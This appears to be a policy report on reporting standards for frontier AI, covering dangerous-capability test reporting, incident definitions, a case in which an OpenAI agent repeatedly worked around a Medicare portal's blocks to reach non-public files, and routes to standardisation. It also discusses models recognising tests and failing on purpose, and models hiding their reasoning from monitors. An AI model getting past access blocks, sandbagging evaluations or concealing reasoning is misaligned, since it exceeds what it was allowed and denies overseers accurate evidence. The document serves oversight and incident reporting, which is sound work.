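In April 2025, OpenAI's report on its model o3 gave a score of 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory protocols. An earlier model, o1, also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but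 few readers could have known how much it affected the comparison between the two models.

To judge a test of a dangerous capability, another expert needs at least this:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The ability tested, and the result that would show it | Without this, the developer can decide what a score means after seeing it |
| The exact model version and the safeguards switched on | A model can look harmless until someone defeats its safeguards |
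| Instructions, tools, time and computing power | The model may have failed only because the testers gave it too little |
| Number of tasks and trials | A few trials can easily miss a rare success |
| Grading method and an example task | The same score could come from recalling facts or from planning an experiment |
| People's scores on the same tasks | A score of 60% may be far above or far below an expert's |
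| Uncertainty | Two scores may differ only by chance |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | The model may have done worse on purpose |

All of these except the last appear in some form in the reporting checklist *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", but it isn't a standard in the ISO/IEC sense. Its first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. For example, a report should describe the graders if people graded the test, or the grading model if grading was automated.

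Some of the criteria concern the developer's decision more than the test. A report should state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. This information is useful because developers often test under commercial time pressure, and a good test is of little help if staff receive the results the evening before launch.

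Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is better than a general exemption for sensitive information, which a developer could use to withhold anything embarrassing.

### How model reports scored

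Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed of the time, and all three predated STREAM. A report that combined the best practice of all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully.

The individual reports did much worse. OpenAI's reporting at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating concretely what would overturn the conclusion.

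The companies also omitted different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. However, the experts had taken the virology test in its harder format.

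All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that scoring took some subjective judgement, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports are more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence of what companies omit when nobody asks for it than of how they report today. Many of the omissions would be easy to fix, since a developer that has run a test already knows, for example, how many questions it contained.

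People who comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift could ask NIST to include a list of items to report, because STREAM's first version offers only preliminary guidance on studies that compare people with and without a model.

### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 attempts at a difficult step in making a pathogen, and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the method used earlier for 20 releases without a catastrophe gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate p:

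p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The clean result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

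Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% thus takes about 3,000 trials if all of them fail, and about 4,700 if one succeeds. Running that many trials is practical for multiple-choice questions but not for cyberattacks that each take hours. In the cyberattack test proposed earlier, which has 20 target systems, the upper limit on the success rate would be 14% even if every attack failed.

The number of trials needed depends on how dangerous a success would be and how much risk an authority accepts, so a standard shouldn't require 3,000 for every test. But it can require the developer to publish the upper limit on the model's success rate, so that readers don't mistake "the model never succeeded" for "the model can't do it".

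Developers can also make a test look larger than it is by repeating tasks. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 tasks with 100 attempts at each. If the model tends to fail the same task for the same reason every time, the repeated attempts add little information about other tasks. In the extreme case, where all attempts at a task have the same result, the developer has only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of about 10%, not 0.1%. A report should therefore give both the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task.

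### When the model recognises the test

These limits apply to the model's success rate in the test. If the model does worse in the test than it could elsewhere, its real success rate can be much higher.

Let r be the rate at which the model would succeed if it tried, and q the share of trials in which it recognises the test and fails on purpose. Its success rate in the test is then r × (1 − q). After 3,000 failures, the upper limit on r is:

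0.1% / (1 − q)

If the model fails on purpose in 90% of trials, its real success rate could be as high as 1%. If it does so in 99% of trials, the rate could be as high as 10%, and if it does so in every trial, the test sets no upper limit. More trials would lower the 0.1% limit, but the developer couldn't learn from them how often the model fails on purpose (q).

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, so repeating the test would have produced the same low reading. Investigators had to measure emissions on the road. A developer can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary internal use, but staff rarely ask it to do anything as dangerous as the test tasks.

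A model can also underperform without intending to mislead. Its safety training may make it refuse a task, or the testers may have written poor instructions. The arithmetic is the same, but these causes are easier to deal with, for instance by testing a version without the safety training or by giving the testers more time.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and evaluators can look for this by checking the models' written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably an evaluation". But in December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A transcript with no such remark is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

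Developers should still report these remarks, together with the success rates in trials with and without them. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the overall score. It would also help to compare the model's performance on dangerous tasks and on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If it can plan a complicated experiment on yeast but makes elementary mistakes when the organism is a pathogen, the cause needs to be investigated.

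Success is harder to explain away than failure, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whatever it believed was happening. A standard can therefore treat a good score as enough to show that a model has reached a threshold, but require more evidence before a developer concludes from a bad score that it hasn't.

### Control incidents and near-misses

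Tests cover only what a developer thought to look for. Incident reports can reveal problems the developer missed, but only if everyone involved agrees on what counts as an incident.

The most useful definitions for frontier developers are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance from October by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA). In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. An incident can meet the definition even if it causes no harm and stays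 entirely inside the company.

A near-miss is an event that almost becomes a control incident. For example, a test network might be open to the internet, but staff discover this before any agent uses the connection.

The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, concerns the target. It covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, and also violations of security policies. One event can meet both definitions, as these invented cases show:

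| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | No, because a person did it |
| An agent looking for an answer breaks into another company's server | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with access to a company account makes a payment nobody approved | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent leak private data | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the agent |

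The last case is controversial. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of such attacks a blind spot. He also complains that the guidance mainly addresses the organisations that train or evaluate agents, although by his count about half of the disclosed incidents affected somebody else. He has a commercial interest because he sells security services to potential victims, but the exclusion does make it harder to set a reporting deadline. A developer may need weeks to establish whether an attacker directed an agent, and the owner of the damaged system needs to know about the incident long before then.

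"Significant" is also too vague for a standard. The agencies leave further work on scoring for the future and ask organisations to set their own severity scores, so two companies could score the same event very differently.

The guidance divides its ten practices into five stages. Each stage can supply part of an incident report:

| Stage | What organisations do | What it can add to a report |
|---|---|---|
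| Prepare | Design controls and get staff ready | Severity criteria, and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents |
| Detect | Monitor agents and check that the monitors work | When the incident happened and when somebody noticed |
| Respond | Preserve evidence and stop the activity | Time-stamped records from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's actions |
| Recover | Verify the controls before agents resume work | The cause, the changes made and the remaining risk the organisation accepted |
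| Report | Notify affected parties, the government and the public | The notices themselves |

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. According to National Law Review, the guidance calls for people to verify the key facts and recommends a cross-check by models from a different family. Organisations should meet their legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They should tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but a standard would need to set a deadline in days.

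### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent, which used an unreleased model, to research public spending on medicine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it worked around the blocks and reached non-public files. The material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government said that the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September.

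The definition of a control incident covers the break-in by OpenAI's agent, although the break-in happened four months before the agencies published the definition. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, so the action was uninstructed. It is harder to say which of the operator's controls the agent compromised, because the Australian government, not OpenAI, had put the blocks on the portal. The case still qualifies because the definition includes implicit policies, and a request to look up health spending obviously implies that the agent must not break into a government server.

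People could disagree about whether the breach was "significant". The portal held no patient records, but the agent got past repeated blocks to answer a research question, which shows a dangerous tendency. For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, since an outsider had gained unauthorised access to its files.

If the blocks had held, many people would have called the event a near-miss. Others could still call it a control incident, because the agent would have exceeded its task by trying to get past the blocks. A standard should define which label applies, because companies will otherwise tend to choose the milder one.

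The Australian government learned of the breach only in September:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the country's cyber agency | 89 |
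| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Several of these dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's statements. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity and discovered the breach. It attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

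The Australian authorities were also slow to act after the email arrived, and they hadn't noticed the breach themselves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. A system's owner may not notice a breach, and so often depends on the developer to report it.

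### What California's deadlines would have required

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Under the reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

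If OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 August, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, and its email on 10 September would have been 11 days late. The email would have met the deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

But the law probably didn't cover the breach. An event is a critical safety incident only if it falls into one of four categories:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare agent did none of this.
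- **Catastrophic harm.** The threshold, according to AGORA, is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the breach suggests harm on this scale.
- **Loss of control.** This counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody has reported an injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this. Goodwin notes that the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The published accounts describe an agent that got round Australia's blocks, not one that deceived OpenAI.

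The law would have done little for Australia even if the breach had qualified. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the reporting section doesn't require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system. California may pass reports on to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the section doesn't mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get anonymised, aggregated information once a year, with the first summary due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

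California's narrow definition is defensible because an emergency office that received a notice every time an agent opened the wrong file could miss the one that mattered. But it also excludes most events from which other developers could learn. The federal FRONTIER bill would cover more. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four categories, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. That would make a case like the Medicare breach much easier to cover.

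New York defines the start of the deadline better. Its text, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. A company can't postpone this deadline by continuing to validate the facts. Under California's wording, a developer could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it had finished its investigation.

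Neither deadline starts until someone notices the incident. In the Medicare case, about 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. The TechRadar article describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. A deadline that starts only at discovery can reward a company for not looking, so a standard should also specify how soon a developer has to search its records.

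### Two draft clauses

The draft for test reports isn't tied to any particular test.

> **Test report**
>
> The developer shall complete a report on each dangerous-capability test before the stage review that relies on it. The report shall state:
>
> a) the ability tested, the result that would show the model has it, and the date the developer set that criterion;
>
> b) the exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the instructions, tools, time and computing power available to the model;
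>
> c) the number of tasks, the number of trials of each task, and the result of every trial, including any excluded;
>
> d) the grading method, and one example task with a graded answer;
>
> e) the number, qualifications and scores of people who attempted the same tasks, or the reason for having no such comparison;
>
> f) the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, or the 95% upper limit if no trial succeeded, using a method that allows for similar results in repeated trials of one task;
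>
> g) how the developer looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, how many trials showed them, and the success rates with and without those trials.
>
> The developer shall publish the report no later than the model's release. It may withhold a detail that could help an attacker if it gives the detail to an independent assessor and publishes the assessor's confirmation.

A model that hides its awareness of the test could still go unnoticed under item g), but the item at least prevents developers from withholding any signs of awareness they find. Outsiders would have to check separately whether the report is true.

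Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop recommended a common format for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The draft below could be a starting point for that work. It lists specific actions instead of using the word "significant", and it applies whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

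> **Incident report**
>
> *Definitions*
>
> **Reportable incident:** an event in which an AI agent, without permission from someone entitled to give it, enters or changes another party's computer system, disables or evades monitoring, copies a model's weights, or spends money.
>
> **Near-miss:** an event in which an agent attempts one of these actions and fails, or in which the developer finds that nothing would have stopped an attempt.
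>
> **Discovery:** the time when anyone working for the developer first knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened.
>
> *Requirements*
>
> a) Within 30 days of any activity by its agents in training, testing or internal use, the developer shall search the records of that activity for reportable incidents and near-misses.
>
> b) Within 72 hours of discovery, the developer shall notify the authority named in Annex C and every outside party whose system, data or money the agent affected. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it shall do so within 24 hours.
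>
> c) The first notice shall give the dates of the incident and its discovery, the model version, the agent's instructions and actions, the systems affected, and what the developer does not yet know. The developer shall try other channels until a person at each affected party confirms receipt.
>
> d) Within 30 days of discovery, the developer shall send the same recipients a full report on the cause (including whether an attacker directed the agent), the evidence, the harm and the corrective action.
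>
> e) Every three months, the developer shall send the authority a summary of its near-misses.

The first notice has to list what is still unknown, and the full report comes later. This answers developers who will object that 72 hours is too short to establish what happened, and it allows for early notices that are wrong, as some will be. OpenAI now accepts the principle of early notice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the Australian hearing it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

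The search in requirement a) would be the largest expense, because agents produce far more records than people can read. Developers would have to use AI models for most of the search, and those models would miss some incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to search the records by 18 July. If OpenAI had found the breach that day, the notice would have been due by 21 July, 51 days before it sent its email.

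## Choosing where to submit a draft and what force it will have

The draft clause on incident reports has no force until an organisation publishes or adopts it. The choice of organisation determines how long that takes, who can object, how easy the text is to correct later, and whether regulators and courts will take notice. The quickest routes mostly have the least legal effect.

### The routes compared

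ISO publishes three kinds of document that are quicker to produce than a full standard and can still contain requirements. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, and it skips the later rounds of voting. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need. It lasts three years and can be extended once for three more, after which the committee has to convert or withdraw it. A workshop agreement comes from an open workshop outside the committees, so a university researcher can take part without joining a national delegation.

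The times for these three are rough estimates, since much depends on how complete the text is at the start.

| Route | Speed | Who takes part | Revision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ISO/IEC standard | 18 to 36 months | National delegations and liaison organisations | Review normally every five years | None by itself, but laws and contracts often refer to such standards |
| Technical specification | One to two years | The same | Review within three years | None by itself |
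| Publicly available specification | Often under a year | The same | Expires after three or six years | None by itself |
| Workshop agreement | Often under a year | Anyone who attends | Expires after six years at most | None by itself, and less authority than a committee's text |
| European harmonised standard | 38 months for the first one on AI | European national delegations | Slow, since the Commission has to cite each new version | Presumption of conformity with EU law |
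| NIST guidance | About five months for the incident practices | Consortium members, and often the public | Whenever NIST chooses | None by itself |
| Best practice from a government institute | Weeks or months | Whoever the institute consults | Whenever the institute chooses | None by itself |
| Industry body | As fast as members agree | Members | Whenever members agree | None, unless members sign contracts or a law backs the body |

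The NIST figure is the time from a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 to October, when NIST and two security agencies issued the practices. According to ExecutiveGov, one task group of NIST's consortium commented on the text. The process was quick partly because it involved far fewer people than an ISO ballot.

A full international standard has an advantage in trade. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to base their product regulations on any relevant international standards. The agreement covers goods, so it is unclear how far this helps with a model that customers use over the internet.

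A draft can also start on a fast route and finish on a slow one. SC 42's parent committee can recognise an outside organisation as a submitter and put its finished specification directly to a vote of national bodies. The Linux Foundation's standards arm used this process for SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. An industry body for frontier AI could do the same if it had a text that other countries would accept.

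### One clause from proposal to publication

A company can't propose an ISO/IEC project itself. To get the incident-report clause onto SC 42's agenda, it would have to persuade a national body, such as ANSI in the United States, or an organisation with liaison status.

The proposer should first look for an existing project. ISO/IEC 25870, on data elements for reporting AI incidents, is at an early stage. The clause's list of what a first notice contains would fit there without a new vote. The duty to search records, the deadlines and the rules on near-misses concern what a developer does, so they probably need a separate project.

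Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural companion to the drafting manual, sets the voting rules. "Participating members" are the countries that have committed to vote and contribute. Abstentions don't count. ISO and IEC revise Part 1 frequently, so a proposer should check the current edition before a ballot.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and at least five that each name an expert |
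| 20 Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Agreement in the working group |
| 30 Committee | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus; if that is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough |
| 40 Enquiry | All national bodies can vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| 50 Approval | Final yes-or-no ballot of eight weeks | The same as at enquiry |
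| 60 Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No further vote |

The committee can skip stage 50 if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. Otherwise the ballots and the shortest comment period add up to 40 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 8), not counting time for writing, translation or resolving comments.

Suppose 30 of SC 42's 45 participating countries vote on the proposal and 21 approve it, which at 70% is enough. The project still doesn't start if only four of the 21 name an expert, which can happen because countries are often more willing to support a standard than to pay somebody to write it.

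The working group would probably have to change the phrase "the authority named in Annex C", because an international committee can't decide which office in each country receives a notice. It could instead write "the authority that the applicable law designates" and add a default recipient for countries with no such law.

When countries comment, they will compare the 72-hour deadline with their own rules. An American delegation might point out that New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. Replacing the number with "promptly" would satisfy everyone but leave the clause without a definite deadline. It would be better to keep 72 hours and let a shorter legal deadline override it.

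A draft with wide support can still fail the double condition at enquiry. Suppose 36 participating members vote, 27 for and nine against, and six other national bodies vote, four for and two against. The draft has the support of 75% of the participating members, but it fails because 11 of the 42 votes, or 26%, are negative. A negative vote counts only if the national body gives technical reasons, so the committee learns what to change before it tries again.

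A technical specification does not go through this ballot. The committee can approve it if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor, and other national bodies have no vote.

Drafts like this usually fail for reasons the proposer can foresee. A project on "AI incidents" in general would be too broad, because it would include car crashes, biased hiring and faulty medical software, and committees that already cover those subjects would object. The draft clause is narrower because it lists four things an agent might do without permission.

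A shortage of experts is harder to fix, because few people outside the large developers have investigated an agent that broke out of a test. The developers used to be largely absent from standards bodies, but in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI reports that it now contributes to a range of standards and pre-standardisation work. It also supports the Appia Foundation, which aims to make developers' safety practices compatible across companies, countries and supply chains.

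Delegations are right to reject a requirement that nobody can verify. An auditor can check whether a developer searched its records within 30 days, but not how well the search worked. The working group could fix this by having the auditor plant ten invented incidents in the records and report how many the developer's search finds.

### How a document acquires legal force

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The code is therefore a stopgap, but it has some legal weight because the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under it when setting a fine.

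A harmonised standard on incident reports would give developers who follow it a presumption of conformity, but only with the duties on incident reporting. An ISO technical specification would give no such presumption, though a developer that has not signed the Code could cite its use of the specification as evidence that it complies by "other means".

California gives standards force indirectly. SB 53 holds a large developer to its own published framework, so if the framework includes a sentence such as "we report incidents in accordance with ISO/IEC 25870", the developer would have a legal duty to follow that otherwise voluntary standard. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

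The effect depends on how the developer words its reference to the standard. OpenAI's governance framework describes its approach as "informed by" standards, including ISO 42001, which would be hard to disprove. A drafter who wants a clause to matter in California should make it easy to cite precisely, with numbered requirements and a fixed edition.

Courts can also use a standard that no law mentions. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care involves. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and their owner argued that most tugs didn't carry them. But the appeals court held the owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because a whole industry can be slow to adopt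 an obvious precaution.

By the same reasoning, a frontier developer couldn't excuse careless containment by pointing out that no standard required better, and following a weak standard wouldn't fully protect it. But negligence law works only after somebody has suffered harm and can prove what caused it. In the Medicare breach, where OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, a court might find little to compensate. And after a catastrophe, the damages could exceed what the developer could pay.

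The most direct method is to write the duties into law, as Australia's government plans to do with its Australian AI Standards. A new regulator would enforce the standards with "significant penalties", drawing on technical advice from the country's AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish their safety frameworks, and respond as the standards change.

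Despite the name, these would be legal rules, not standards in the ISO/IEC sense. They are still proposals, with no draft bill or start date. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another was to explore protections for those who report incidents and near-misses, which the announcement of the new law did not cover. Both are opportunities to propose the incident-report clause. The second matters because a company will look less hard for near-misses if a regulator can punish it for what it finds.

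### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three American developers want to create a body of their own. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the AI body would have the US government's backing, funding from the developers, and a board with a majority of independent technical experts. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

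The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the American aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

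Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

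The planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with CAISSI. They were still considering who would lead it and had not yet approached some of the candidates.

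The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Without the draft order, the new authority would have no public supervisor and no compulsory members, so a developer that disliked a result could leave.

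The government did endorse a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company would have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) still considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

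After a White House meeting on 3 December, the accord's signers agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Several of the largest developers are therefore writing their own rules now. A drafter with a finished clause could offer it to them this month, although each company can set its own minimum.

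### Government institutes and international standards

CAISSI has the technical staff to write useful guidance, and the October incident practices show that it can do so quickly. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making it the federal government's main institution for frontier safety. But CAISSI can't compel developers to follow its guidance, and it has little money. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that CAISSI would receive about $10 million this year, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. The British figure doesn't appear to be for a single year, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still large. 李 reports that some of those planning the industry body doubt CAISSI can meet the growing demand for tests.

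CAISSI also belongs to the executive branch, so a president can change its priorities. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. A standards committee would be less exposed to a change of government, but slower.

On 12 October, Britain's AISI set out a plan to help frontier developers agree on technical best practice, which could later inform standards. It hasn't submitted a draft to a standards body, and its advice isn't binding. AISI is well placed to see what works because it tests models from several developers and can compare practices they keep from each other.

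However, AI companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. This autumn the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The British government has since announced that the institute is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If the institute lost access again, its best practice could soon lag behind the latest models.

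Government institutes also test in different ways. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained about this. As a remedy, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on 21 September for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other.

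OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work through existing networks that include Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The standards could cover the measurement of capabilities, progress towards self-improving AI, human oversight of automated research, and severity levels for incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that the standards would not automatically lead to licensing or compulsory review before release. OpenAI argues that different national rules would split up evaluations and reports and make cross-border risks harder to deal with, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*.

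This proposal comes from a company, OpenAI, and is not a project at a standards body. Its argument about borders is sound, because an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system three months earlier. American leadership is harder to justify to other countries. China isn't among the countries OpenAI suggested, and a network without it would leave out the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

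Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have promised to develop and follow common technical standards by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. But the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### Objections to industry-led standards

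In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris call, but he objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

This kind of capture has happened before. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies from antitrust law. The founders of an industry body for frontier AI would not need to recruit voters, because they would control the body from the start.

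Supporters reply that only the developers have the necessary knowledge and money. Hassabis wrote that paying for leading researchers and large-scale tests would require substantial funding, mostly from industry. To prevent capture, he proposed a board with an independent majority and seats for government and open-source representatives. That would help if the companies couldn't choose or dismiss the independent members. But members who depend on the companies for next year's budget might still hesitate to fail a company's flagship model.

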